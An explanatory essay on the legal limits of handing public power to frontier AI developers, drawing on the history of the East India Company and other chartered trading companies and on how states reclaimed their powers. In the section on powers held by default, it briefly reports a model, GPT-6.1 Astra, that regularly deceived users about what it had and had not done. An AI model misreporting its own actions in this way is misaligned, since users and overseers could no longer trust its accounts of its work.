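# Legal limits on handing public powers to private AI developers

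## Public power and how private firms come to hold it

Public power is authority to bind people, punish them, tax them, police them or decide what they are entitled to, without the consent of each person affected. States hold most of it, but for centuries governments have also delegated some of it to private bodies. Trading corporations ruled territory under government charters. In the United States today, a private corporation drafts the national doping rules for thoroughbred racing and fines people who break them. Legislatures and courts have set limits on such arrangements. It is not settled how far those limits apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The answer depends largely on how a firm acquired its power.

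### The landlord and the tax collector

Not all power is public. A landlord who raises the rent can make a tenant's life miserable, and in a tight market the tenant may have nowhere better to go. But she owes rent because she signed a lease, which she can end, though with some difficulty. People owe taxes without signing anything, even if they voted against the tax or had no vote, and moving across town does not end the obligation. Enforcement also differs. A landlord with an unpaid bill has to ask a court for an eviction order, which public officers carry out, while a tax collector works for the same state as those officers.

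A landlord's power is market power, which lets a seller or owner set hard terms because the other side has few alternatives. Competition law, rent control and consumer law address it. The limits on public power belong to a different body of law, which does not apply to a firm merely because it is large.

The philosopher Morris Cohen argued in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927) that the line between private property and public power is much less firm than lawyers pretend. He pointed out that a property right is a right to exclude other people from a thing, so if they need the thing to live, the owner can make them do what he wants. In his words, "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings", *imperium* being the Roman word for a ruler's command. When a court holds that a gas company may earn six per cent on its investment, it assigns the company a share of goods that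 nobody has yet produced, which Cohen regarded as a power to tax. He also doubted that a steelworker who needs a job bargains with his employer any more freely than some medieval subjects bargained with their lords.

Cohen held that some government is necessary and that property is one form of it, so people should judge property by the standards they apply to any other form. He was not arguing against private property. His argument leaves a grey zone around the definition, because "consent" covers both a contract that a person could easily refuse and one that nobody in her position could refuse. Meta's agent Muse, which carries out tasks for its user, falls inside this zone. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). A charge on every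 purchase somewhat resembles a sales tax, but it is a price for now because shoppers can avoid it by buying some other way. If most shops sold only through Muse, calling the charge a price would be harder to defend.

Other writers define governing much more broadly. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that AI systems that rank speech, filter job applicants and triage claims already govern, and so do the developers who write the guardrails that shape what users can say and find out through a model. He asks whether the people subject to this power accept it as rightful, and he doubts that better internal procedures at a company can settle that, since no political community authorised the company to make the rules. That is a question about legitimacy, while legal limits mostly depend on the narrower matter of where the power comes from and what it can do to a person who never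 agreed to it. Some of Abiri's examples meet the narrow definition anyway. For instance, a person whose claim for a public benefit is sorted by a vendor's software did not choose the vendor.

### Four routes

Private firms come to hold public power, or something close to it, by express grant, by contract, by dependence and by default.

The most obvious way for a private firm to gain public power is an express grant, in which a charter or statute names a private body, or a class of them, and gives it authority. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes one such body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that proposes nationwide rules on doping, medication and track safety, opens investigations, imposes fines and sues in federal court. Other grants are more modest. American telecommunications carriers must pay into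 a fund that subsidises service. The private non-profit company that runs the fund estimates costs and projects the carriers' revenues, but a federal agency sets the rate. In AI, an example would be a statute that licensed independent verification organizations, private bodies that check AI developers or their systems, and allowed only the models they had passed to be sold.

Under a contract, the government keeps its authority and hires a firm to do part of the work. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two AI examples. Judges around the United States have for years used COMPAS, a commercial algorithm, to assess risk in criminal sentencing, and by 2023 American police had run nearly a million face searches through Clearview AI. The judge still passes the sentence and the officer still makes the arrest. In practice, though, whoever designed the risk score has already decided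 which facts about a defendant count as risk, and a busy judge may have little other information to weigh against it.

A state often comes to depend on a firm through a contract, though no document grants the firm this power. The state still has the legal authority to act but cannot use it without the firm, because no substitute exists or switching would take years. The firm can then set conditions. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic clashed over the company's wish to rule out some military uses of its model Claude. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats the dispute as a contest over whether a private company may withhold a capability from the state.

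Default differs from the other ways firms come to hold public power because the government does nothing. The law leaves a question open, and the firm answers it because someone has to. If Chesterman (2026) is right in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, most of the important questions about frontier AI are settled this way. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. The company ran the tests, judged the results and made the decision. By then the US government had provided for scrutiny of frontier models before release, but the scheme was voluntary and its benchmarking was classified.

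Strictly speaking, OpenAI exercised no public power when it scrapped the model, since scrapping a model binds nobody. The case still belongs on the list because releasing the model would have put people who never dealt with the company at risk, and because in other industries a state makes the final decision on comparable questions, such as whether a drug is safe enough to sell.

Private firms have come to hold public power by default partly because knowledge and money have moved to industry. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models tracked by Stanford University's AI index. In 2021 Google spent about $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory alone, as much as the US government allotted to all non-defence academic research on AI. Model makers usually know more than anyone downstream about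 how to test a system and what its danger signs look like. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) calls arrangements that build on this advantage "frontier-provider sovereignty" and credits them with letting a developer act before a dangerous capability spreads. Governments have also held back on purpose. According to Chesterman, states outside the European Union have hesitated to pass new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving the work elsewhere.

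### What a constitution, a statute, a contract and an agency each do

A constitution determines who may hold governmental authority and what the government may not do to people. Under the US Constitution, only Congress holds the federal legislative power, and no one acting for the federal government may take a person's "life, liberty, or property" without due process of law. The Supreme Court derived the private nondelegation doctrine from these provisions. The doctrine bars giving federal power to a private body that acts without government supervision. Judges apply it through the subordination test, by checking whether a public agency keeps authority over what the private body does. These rules limit the government and the power it gives away, so they mostly don't apply to a company that has received no power from the government.

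A statute is an ordinary law that a legislature passes and can later amend or repeal. Legislators can use one to grant authority, attach conditions to it or take it back. They can also impose duties on firms that hold no grant, which makes a statute the natural way to limit power that a firm holds by default. Curl and Rozenshtein count over 1,200 AI bills in American states in 2025, nearly double the number the year before, and almost 150 that became law. The totals are a limited guide to what the laws cover. Colorado's best-known AI law concerns bias in automated decisions, and California's concerns catastrophic risks from frontier models. Neither specifies who may set the terms on which a police force uses a model.

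A contract binds the parties who signed it. A government buyer can require audits, limit how the product is used and reserve a right to cancel, and it can sue if the supplier breaks the terms. The supplier can also set terms, including limits on the customer. But contracts rarely help the people the work affects. A defendant given a high risk score, for example, did not sign the agreement between the court system and the software company, and usually cannot enforce it.

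Agencies can supervise private firms continuously, which a constitution or contract cannot do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) describes agencies as expert bodies that legislatures create and to which they delegate power over specialised problems. In the telecommunications example, the Federal Communications Commission appoints the private company's board, approves its budget and may revise its projections. But agencies can drift from their public purpose under pressure from inside or from the industry they oversee, and they have only the authority that statutes give them.

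These tools fit some of the four routes poorly. The private nondelegation doctrine works on express grants because a court can strike down a statute that gives a racing authority too much power. No such statute lies behind OpenAI's decision to scrap or release a model, so a judge applying the doctrine would have nothing to strike down. A right to cancel is a strong remedy against a contractor the government can replace, but it may be of little use against a supplier the government depends on, because cancelling means losing the capability.

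Clearview built its face recognition database by scraping billions of pictures of people from sites such as Facebook. Plaintiffs sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law and several other states' privacy laws, and won a $50 million settlement. Massachusetts restricted police use of face recognition, and some cities banned their agencies from using it. The lawsuit was about how Clearview got the pictures, while the restrictions and bans limited who in government could search them. People in states with neither kind of law gained nothing from these measures, except perhaps indirectly.

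### How far the frontier developers reach

These companies operate at a scale that is new even by the standards of the internet. OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, and over 100 million paying subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). It took less than four years to reach a billion weekly users, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* (The News in Data, 2026).

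Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up 350 million in a year, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Because that figure is monthly, it cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's. Much of the use does not go through an app, because other firms build Google's models into their own products through a programming interface. That traffic had grown by 40 per cent in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. OpenAI said it had more than two million business customers, CTV News reported. People can therefore be affected by a frontier model without having opened an account with any provider.

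AI systems have also begun to act on their users' behalf. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, became available on its Plus plan worldwide on December 2, 2026, and the company switched them on by default for its large corporate customers. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television has dropped in price since the user bought it, checks the shop's price-matching policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. An agent like this needs access to messages, email and sometimes bank accounts, and its maker's rules about what it may do in effect limit what the user can do through it.

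User counts are a poor guide to a developer's public power, because a person who dislikes ChatGPT's rules can easily switch to Gemini. The counts matter more for people who cannot switch, such as an applicant whose prospective employer screens candidates with one particular model.

### Quasi-sovereign power

Some private power goes beyond carrying out a delegated government task. From here on, quasi-sovereign power means the power of a private body that works in practice like a state's, because the body binds people, is hard for them to leave, and has no effective superior. A body must meet all three conditions. The landlord does not, since the tenant can move and a court can overrule him. The racing authority comes closer. Its rules bind trainers, who can escape them only by giving up thoroughbred racing, but a federal agency can reverse its penalties.

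The phrase has an almost unrelated meaning in US courts, where a "quasi-sovereign interest" belongs to a state and gives it standing, the right to bring a case, on behalf of its residents at large. In the leading case, *Alfred L. Snapp & Son, Inc. v. Puerto Rico* (1982), Puerto Rico alleged that Virginia apple growers had turned away its workers in favour of foreign ones in the 1978 harvest. The growers answered that only 787 jobs were at stake, in a population of about three million. The U.S. Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because a state has an interest of its own in its residents' health and economic well-being, and courts must count indirect harm as well as the jobs themselves. A state suing an AI company for harm to its population might well rely on this doctrine.

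The lack of an effective superior is the hardest of the three conditions to judge, because a government may have authority over a firm and not use it. US export controls on advanced chips have shown that Washington can restrict access to the computing power that frontier models require. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of certain models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on chips. Chesterman takes the episode as a sign of how contingent state power is. It surely also shows that the government had the power, since an administration that chooses to drop a rule can still make one. A government that tried and failed to enforce its law against a firm would be better evidence of a weak superior, and Chesterman does report that technology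 companies' lawyers have hopelessly outmatched the government's in antitrust and intellectual property cases.

He also compares today's technology giants with the East India Company, which had its own army in the early nineteenth century. He concedes that they lack the company's economic and military weight, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

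## How trading companies came to govern territory

The East India Company was two centuries old when it had the army Chesterman mentions. It began in London in September 1599, when 101 people subscribed £30,133 to open a direct trade with the East. It was a chartered company, a private trading corporation created by a formal grant from the state, with exclusive rights and often some powers of government. By 1772 it controlled the taxes of Bengal and kept about 30,000 soldiers. The company got some of its powers by petitioning the English Crown, but it gained others by war and bargaining in India, including the largest, which nobody in London had granted.

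### A monopoly and some by-laws

Elizabeth I granted the East India Company its charter on 31 December 1600, after delaying it for fifteen months to avoid offending Spain during peace talks. Ilbert's *The Government of India* (1922) describes the charter's terms, which were modest. Members could elect a governor and a board of twenty-four, make "reasonable" rules for their ships and staff, and fine or imprison anyone who broke them, as long as no rule conflicted with English law. English towns and merchant companies already had similar powers to make by-laws. Sailors accepted the rules when they signed on for a voyage.

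The monopoly, however, bound people who had not agreed to it. For fifteen years, only the company and its licensees could trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, an area that included the Indian and Pacific oceans. Any other English merchant who sailed there risked prison and the loss of ship and cargo. The queen could end the monopoly on two years' notice if the trade did not profit the realm. James I made the charter perpetual in 1609 but kept a similar right, on three years' notice.

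Elizabeth's charter gave the company no explicit power to wage war or conduct diplomacy. According to the modern commentary in *Charter of the East India Company*, this put the company at a clear disadvantage to its Dutch rival, which had both powers.

### Courts, coins and war

The first added powers concerned discipline. By-laws were not enough to deal with murder or mutiny on a long voyage, so the company at first obtained a royal commission for each fleet's commander, letting him apply martial law. In 1615 James I let the company issue these commissions itself, though a jury had to decide any capital case. In 1623 he extended the power to offences that its employees committed on land.

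The company had long raised money through temporary funds, which it wound up and shared out among the investors. Oliver Cromwell's charter of 1657 gave it permanent capital, separate from its investors, as Watson (2026) explains in *Reining in Big Tech Corporations*. A firm that must return its investors' money every few years can buy pepper but will struggle to garrison a fort for decades. Investors also benefited from the change, receiving dividends of 840 per cent on their original stake between 1657 and 1691.

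Charles II then granted powers that went well beyond trade. His charter of April 1661 allowed the company to fortify its settlements, send warships and soldiers to defend them, and make war or peace with any non-Christian people in the places where it traded. Its governors could also judge everyone living under the company, in civil and criminal cases, by English law. This included residents of any origin, according to the notes in *Selected Documents on Eighteenth Century Anglo-Indian Legal History*. An Indian weaver living in Madras, then the company's chief settlement, thus came under the jurisdiction of a London trading firm without having agreed to it.

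The company took seventeen years to use the judicial powers in its 1661 charter. Until then, a few of its officers at Madras settled petty cases in the choultry, a local courthouse, and nobody had the means to try serious crimes. In 1678 the Madras council decided that the charter let it try anyone for anything, and resolved to sit as a court in the fort's chapel every Wednesday and Saturday.

Charles II received Bombay as part of his Portuguese wife's dowry. In 1668 he passed it to the East India Company for a rent of £10 a year, with power to make laws for the island's inhabitants. Ilbert sees this as the point when the trading association began turning into a territorial sovereign. The company gained the right to mint coins at Bombay in 1677, and a charter of 1683 let it raise armies and declare war on the "heathen nations" of Asia and America. Charles kept the sovereign right over the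 company's forts and could intervene in matters of war and peace whenever he chose.

James II went further in 1687 by letting the company itself charter a town corporation at Madras, a power that normally belonged to the Crown. The mayor and aldermen could tax the residents for a town hall, a jail and a school. The cabinet discussed whether the charter should carry the royal seal or the company's. The company's governor argued for the company's seal, saying that people in India who held office directly from the king would have the "wind of extraordinary honour in their heads" and the company would have to remove them. Ilbert thinks he had in mind a recent quarrel between John St John, a judge with a royal commission, and the company's governor at Surat, who had limited St John's jurisdiction to maritime cases.

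A royal charter of 1726 set up more regular courts at Madras, Bombay and Calcutta and allowed appeals to the king in council in the more important cases. After 1753 these courts could hear a suit between Indians only if both sides agreed. This restored some consent on paper, but in Bombay the rule seems never to have taken effect, according to a legal writer whom Ilbert cites.

### Bengal, 1756 to 1765

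Despite these powers, the company held little land in the mid-eighteenth century, mostly trading posts on or near the coast. In 1686 it had gone to war with the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India, and by 1690 it had lost. Afterwards it traded with the emperor's permission. It negotiated a licence for Bengal in 1717, and ten years later Bengal's exports made up 70 per cent of its trade.

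In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (provincial ruler) of Bengal, captured Calcutta. Robert Clive, the company's commander, retook the town in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey on 23 June. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava 2022) puts the financial gains from the victory at £232 million in today's money. The nawabs who followed owed their position to the company and paid for it. A House of Commons committee later published a list of proven payments by Bengal's princes and others between 1757 and 1766, which totalled £5,940,987, excluding a separate grant to Clive. In 1760 the company also obtained the districts of Burdwan, Midnapur and Chittagong, its first large tract of territory.

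George II's government issued two charters on the East India Company's spoils of war. The second, in 1758, let the company keep plunder taken by its own forces and give up conquered land by treaty, unless it had taken that land from the subjects of a European power. The power to give up land implies a power to hold it, but the charter did not specify how a trading company should govern the land it kept.

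In a second war, about 7,000 company troops defeated an army of nearly 40,000 at Buxar in October 1764, by the National Army Museum's count. The Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, was on the losing side, and in August 1765 he granted the company the *diwani*, the right to the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Clive, by then back in Calcutta as governor, had argued that year that the company must "become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name".

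A nawab stayed in office on a pension and remained responsible for law and order, including criminal justice, although the East India Company had the money and the soldiers. Indian officials went on collecting the taxes until 1772. Clive told the company's directors that this arrangement would avoid "umbrage" among the other Europeans in Bengal, who might refuse to recognise the company as its ruler.

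The East India Company held the right to collect Bengal's revenues under a grant from the Mughal emperor it had just defeated. No English charter had provided for this, and Ilbert calls the grant a fiction.

### Soldiers and revenue

In its early years the company had only a handful of guards at its trading posts. In 1748, after the wars between Britain and France had reached India, it copied the French and raised a small body of sepoys (Indian infantry) at Madras. By 1763 its three armies had grown to about 18,000 men, according to the encyclopedia article *Indian Army*: 9,000 at Madras, 6,680 in Bengal and 2,550 at Bombay. By 1805 they had about 154,500 men.

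Estimates of the East India Company's army in the late 1760s vary. Clive told the House of Commons in 1769 that it had 50,000 men, but the historian W. E. H. Lecky, whom Ilbert quotes, put it at about 30,000 in the same period. Clive was arguing for the company's importance, so the lower figure seems safer. It also fits better with a 1767 return, which lists 15,490 sepoys and 2,502 Europeans on the south-east coast. About one soldier in seven there was European, and the pay of the rest depended on Indian taxes.

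Clive's estimate of the revenue was also high. He put it at between five and six million pounds a year, but Watson gives a total of over £20 million for the six years after 1765, or nearer three and a half million a year. Clive may have been counting income from outside Bengal. The surplus over those six years was £4 million, so roughly four-fifths of the revenue went on costs.

The company had won its tax revenue with troops, and it now needed that revenue to pay more troops. Clive said so explicitly in 1765, when he urged the directors to bring their three European regiments up to a thousand men each as the only way to secure "Riches and Stability".

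The shareholders in London saw mainly the riches, and they forced the dividend up from 6 to 10 per cent in 1766 and to 12½ per cent in 1767, against the wishes of the directors, who knew about the company's debts. The company paid about a million pounds a year in tributes and pensions to the emperor, the nawab and others. Its servants, on tiny salaries (at one time £80 a year for a member of a governing council), made fortunes from private trade, bribes and extortion. In 1769 Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore, dictated peace to the company after defeating its forces in the south, and in 1770 a famine killed more than a third of the people of Bengal. In July 1772 the directors admitted that they were £1,293,000 short of what they had to pay over the next three months.

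### The Dutch and South African companies

The Dutch East India Company started with much more power. Its 1602 charter from the States-General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, gave it a monopoly over the same seas for twenty-one years and allowed it to make war and peace, build forts, found colonies, seize foreign ships and coin money. The States-General also took more precautions than Elizabeth had, requiring an oath of fidelity and reserving the right to inspect the accounts.

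The Dutch company took the port of Jakarta in 1619 and renamed it Batavia. Two years later it conquered the Banda Islands, the world's source of nutmeg, and killed or drove out most of the people who lived there. Conquest arguably came within its power to make war. Authority is harder to find for its directors' claim to the States-General in 1644 that the places they had captured were the property of merchants, who could sell them to anyone they liked, even the king of Spain.

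The British South Africa Company received its charter in October 1889. Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate behind it, already had a concession from Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, in what is now Zimbabwe. The charter let the company keep order, maintain a police force and make ordinances, which a British minister had to approve. Although the concession covered only minerals, the company promised settlers farms and in 1890 sent several hundred settlers and police into Mashonaland. In 1893 it conquered Lobengula's kingdom. At the end of 1895 its administrator, Leander Starr Jameson, invaded the Transvaal, a neighbouring republic, without any authority under the charter. He had about 500 men and surrendered within days.

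### Distance, money and shares

Distance is the usual explanation, but it accounts for only part of this history. It explains why the directors could not control Clive. A ship took about five months to reach India, so a question sent to London took about ten months to be answered, long enough for a war to start and finish. Distance explains less well why governments used companies at all, since they could have sent royal governors on the same ships. It also does not explain Jameson, who invaded the Transvaal even though London had had a telegraph cable to southern Africa since 1879.

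Money was a major reason trading companies came to govern territory. Beyond European waters, Ilbert writes, force ruled and trade competition meant war, so a nation that wanted the trade needed forts and warships there. A company with a monopoly would pay for them. Charles II, who had held Bombay himself, transferred it to the East India Company for £10 a year.

The company also lent the government money, and ministers learned to charge for each renewal of its privileges. By 1708 the state owed the company £3.2 million. The company provided a further £200,000 without interest for an extension in 1730, and lent more than £1 million at 3 per cent for another in 1744. In 1767 Parliament let the company keep its Indian territories and revenues for two years in return for £400,000 a year, which gave the British treasury a direct stake in Bengal's taxes.

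Political weakness in India mattered at least as much as the companies' charters. The English East India Company had much the same legal powers when it lost to the Mughal Empire in 1690 as when it beat the emperor in 1764. By the 1750s the empire was breaking up into successor kingdoms, and the British and the French were backing rival rulers.

Lawmakers who held shares played a part, but it is easy to overrate. Sir Josiah Child, who dominated the company in the 1680s, persuaded James II to buy its stock and later spent lavishly on bribes to get its charter renewed in 1693. Ilbert takes this partly from Thomas Macaulay, a historian hostile to James. Clive, a shareholder, sat in the House of Commons. Interests like these help explain why Parliament and the Crown kept renewing the company's privileges, but they cannot explain Plassey, which nobody in London had voted on. The link was more open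 in South Africa, where Rhodes put two dukes, both members of the House of Lords, on his company's board.

### Trader turned ruler, or ruler from the start?

Historians disagree about when the company became a government. In the older account, it was a trader until Plassey and a ruler afterwards. Ilbert ends his "trading period" at 1765. Macaulay told Parliament in 1833 that anyone judging the company by its constitution would have thought it as little suited to running an empire as the Merchant Tailors' Company, a London guild. A passage on the excerpts site Book Excerptise traces the same idea to Adam Smith, who called the combination of merchant and sovereign a "strange absurdity".

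Philip Stern argues that the English East India Company was a "company-state", a company that itself acted as a government, long before it ruled Bengal. *'A Politie of Civill & Military Power'* (Stern 2008) places the foundations of the company-state in the late seventeenth century. Stern's later book, *The Company-State*, describes how the company was already raising taxes, looking after public health, founding colonies and making war. According to a reviewer in Reviews in History, Stern shows that the ideas and structures of territorial expansion were in place before the Battle of Plassey in 1757.

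In the 1680s the directors of the English East India Company wrote that the authority of the Crown and Parliament stopped at England, Wales and the town of Berwick-upon-Tweed. They told their staff to take Mughal grants in the company's name, not the English nation's. In 1689 they wrote to Bombay that revenue mattered as much as trade because it "must make us a nation in India".

Ilbert knew that letter too. He called it famous and thought it foreshadowed the annexations of the next century, so the two accounts differ less over the evidence than over how much weight to give ambition. Ambition should not get too much weight, because the letter dates from 1689, when the company was losing its war with the Mughals. The company governed Madras and Bombay, and people there had to obey it, but the emperor could still force it to submit. After 1765 no ruler in Bengal could overrule it, and London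 could do so only with a ten-month delay. Stern argues persuasively that the company was a government by the 1680s, but its power became quasi-sovereign only once it controlled Bengal.

Srivastava looked for the change in the minutes of 16,740 meetings of the company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. She found that the directors at first treated their authority as a privilege lent by the Crown and, after the conquest of Bengal, came to claim it as their own right. In 1698 they petitioned Parliament in defence of their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in the 1770s they spoke of rights alone. Her yearly counts are weaker evidence than this change in wording, because she counts a broad range of talk about "rights" as talk about sovereignty. Her highest count is for 1773, when Parliament was legislating on the company and any firm would have talked about its rights.

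According to a review in The Wire, Rupali Mishra's book *A Business of State* shows that the East India Company and the English state were closely tied from the beginning, contrary to those who still treat the empire as the accidental result of a trading firm's activities.

In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman ask why several European countries had trading companies that governed territory, and why they stopped having them. As Srivastava summarises their argument, rulers wanted distant trade and conquest without having to finance or manage it. Handing over sovereign powers seemed natural because towns, ship captains and colonial governors already held some of them. By the nineteenth century states no longer needed the companies as substitutes for their own power, and people had come to assume that only states should govern. Rhodes's British South Africa Company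 does not fit that last point well. Ministers chartered it in 1889 even though they knew how the East India Company had ended, largely because they wanted the territory north of the Transvaal and did not want to pay for it.

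## How governments and courts took those powers back

In 1624, the English Crown sued the Virginia Company and took over its colony.

James I chartered the Virginia Company in 1606 and later let it govern the settlement at Jamestown. In March 1622 Powhatan warriors killed 347 colonists, about a quarter of the English there. The company was close to bankruptcy, and rival groups of shareholders were taking their quarrels to the king. In 1623 the Privy Council, the king's advisers, ordered an investigation, and that October it asked the company to exchange its charter for one that put the king in control. The shareholders voted against it. The attorney general then brought an action called *quo warranto* ("by what warrant"), which requires the holder of a privilege to prove its right to it. About six months later, on 24 May 1624, the Court of King's Bench ruled for the Crown, and Virginia became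 a royal colony.

Forfeiture was quick and cost the Crown little, since the shareholders got no compensation. But the king could dismiss the judges, so he had a good chance of getting a charter back however the holder had governed. Charles II used the same action against the City of London in the 1680s and won. Parliament reversed that judgment in 1690, after his brother had lost the throne. The writ's bad reputation may be one reason later ministers dealt with the East India Company through Parliament.

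### Conditions on a rescue loan

Parliament first closely examined the East India Company's conquests in 1766, when the House of Commons set up an inquiry and Lord Chatham, who led the government, challenged the company's right to Bengal's revenues. The company was solvent then and could bargain. It kept the revenues in return for a yearly payment to the Treasury, and Parliament capped its dividend at 10 per cent. *The East India Company and the Crown* (1969), an essay in the Malaya Law Review, identifies one of the 1767 Acts as Parliament's first direct recognition that the company held territory.

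The company's position was much weaker in 1772, when it could not pay its bills. The next year Parliament lent it £1.4 million and forbade any dividend above 6 per cent until it had repaid the loan. A companion statute, the Regulating Act of 1773, passed eleven months after the directors admitted the shortfall. It named a governor-general and four councillors to run Bengal and barred them from trading privately or taking gifts. It also created a Supreme Court at Calcutta, whose judges the Crown chose, and required the directors to show ministers what their staff wrote from India about revenue, war and government.

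The Regulating Act left Bengal in the company's hands without settling who owned it. In May 1773 the Commons had resolved that whatever the company acquired by treaty with foreign princes belonged to the state, but the Act did not include this principle. In 1830 two judges at Calcutta reviewed the statutes and concluded that the company had held its conquests for the Crown all along.

Mill, an early historian of British India, described a worse flaw in the Act. Parliament had set up two independent powers, the council and the court, without defining the limits of each one's authority. The judges were soon ordering zemindars, the landholders who collected the land tax, to come to Calcutta over ordinary debts. The council, which depended on that tax, saw this as an attack on the government. Parliament removed revenue matters from the court's jurisdiction in 1781.

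### A board that could rewrite the letters

The company asked for financial relief again in 1783, while parliamentary committees were reporting on extortion and needless wars in India. Charles James Fox's government proposed to hand the whole administration to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Lords rejected the bill after George III let peers know that he would treat anyone who voted for it as an enemy. William Pitt the Younger, who replaced Fox, passed a milder Act in August 1784.

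Pitt's India Act created a Board of Control of ministers and other privy councillors, which lasted until 1858. The Board could read every East India Company despatch on war, government or revenue, change it, and make the directors send the changed version. The directors kept the trade and the right to appoint staff, which was very valuable to them and their friends. Parliament did not have to wait for the Company's charter to expire or prove wrongdoing.

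The 1784 Act gave the government much more control over the company in London than in India. It declared that schemes of conquest were repugnant to the "honour, and policy of this nation", but over the next thirty-five years the company conquered Mysore and most of the Maratha lands. Governors could still start a war and explain it afterwards. The arrangement also made it hard to assign blame, since directors could blame the Board and ministers could blame the directors. *Government of India*, Ilbert's history, calls it "double government", in which the company shared its sovereignty with the Crown and its own share shrank over time.

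### Impeaching one man

The House of Commons could also prosecute a company official before the House of Lords. It impeached Warren Hastings, who had been governor-general until 1785, on charges of extorting money from Indian rulers and their families and taking gifts. Edmund Burke led the prosecution. The trial opened in February 1788 and ended in April 1795, after 148 days of hearings. By then only 29 peers voted, and they acquitted him.

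Hastings spent around £70,000 on his defence, and the East India Company, whose conduct was on trial with his, gave him a pension of £4,000 a year. Impeachment could ruin a man or frighten his successors, but it took no power away from the company. Hastings had already resigned, so it did not remove him from office either.

### Letting the monopoly lapse

The company's exclusive trading rights ran for fixed terms, usually twenty years, so its rivals could challenge them at each renewal. Merchants in ports such as Liverpool and Glasgow wanted the India trade, and in 1813 Parliament opened it to them. The company kept its monopoly on tea and on trade with China until 1833, when Parliament ended that too and told the company to close its commercial business.

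The East India Company's trading monopoly ended when its term ran out, so nobody had to prove misconduct. But the monopoly was the part of the grant that other British merchants hated, and the people the company taxed and judged had no vote on any of it. The company lost its trading privileges over the same half-century in which it became the paramount power in India (Philips, 1940, *The East India Company 1784-1834*). After 1833 it no longer traded but still governed its territories, in trust for the Crown. Parliament compensated its shareholders with a guaranteed dividend of 10½ per cent, about £630,000 a year, charged to India's revenues and so paid by Indian taxpayers.

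### Transfer to the Crown

In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the company's Bengal army rebelled, and the revolt spread across northern India. In August 1858 Parliament transferred the company's remaining powers to the Crown. The transfer took only fifteen months from the start of the revolt, largely because earlier Acts had already given ministers the final say on policy and made the Crown the legal owner of the territory. Shareholders kept receiving their dividend until 1874, when Parliament redeemed their stock at twice its face value and dissolved the company.

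The transfer ended the company's rule, but most officials stayed in place. Section 65 of the 1858 Act let people sue the new Secretary of State for India in any case where they could have sued the company, so judges had to work out which cases those were.

### Buying a company out

From 1886, the Royal Niger Company held a charter to govern territory along the lower Niger, in what is now Nigeria. Unlike the East India Company in 1858, it was profitable and could ask for payment in return for giving up its powers.

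Accounts differ on what turned the British government against the Royal Niger Company. *Who sold Nigeria to the British for £865k in 1899?* (Africa Is Country, 2014) credits the company's 1895 war with Brass, a trading state in the Niger Delta, which turned British opinion against it. But that war came four years before the government acted, and rivalry with France fits the dates better. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, praised the company in Parliament but warned that its free hand had nearly caused a terrible war, according to *Africa*, a short report in the Manawatu Herald, a New Zealand newspaper. Britain settled its West African borders with France in June 1898 and March 1899. On 15 June 1899, according to *Europe and Africa*, the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told the Treasury that he wanted to relieve the company of its political powers. The government and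 the company reached a deal within fifteen days.

The deal cost up to £865,000. Hicks Beach had conceded to the Commons more than a year earlier that the government could not revoke the charter without proper compensation, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. In the debates on the Royal Niger Company Bill, one MP complained that the company was getting back its whole capital plus a bonus of £100,000, shedding £24,000 a year in administrative costs, and keeping its trading profits. He added that a member of the government that negotiated the deal held shares in the company.

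Before the charter, the company's predecessor had paid to secure political rights along the river. Hicks Beach told the Commons in July 1899 that earlier governments had let the company recover this money as a £250,000 debt secured on the customs and other revenues of the territory. The people of the lower Niger were therefore paying, through those revenues, for the company's political rights over them.

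Another opponent of the bill called the company's administrative deficit "bogus" and predicted that the precedent would eventually cost Britain £10 million, because Rhodes's British South Africa Company would demand the same treatment. That company did demand it, and Britain paid it £3.75 million when its rule in Southern Rhodesia ended in 1923.

### Suing a company that was also a government

These measures did nothing for people whom a company had wronged. They had to sue, and judges had to decide whether to treat the company as a merchant or a government.

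In *Moodalay v Morton* (1785), the plaintiffs had leased from the East India Company the right to supply Madras with tobacco for ten years. The company ousted them early and gave the lease to others. They sued in Chancery, the English court that could compel a party to disclose evidence or render accounts, and the company's lawyers cited its sovereign powers as a defence. The judge, Lloyd Kenyon, held that although the company might have a sovereign's rights, it had made a private contract and had to answer for it like anyone else.

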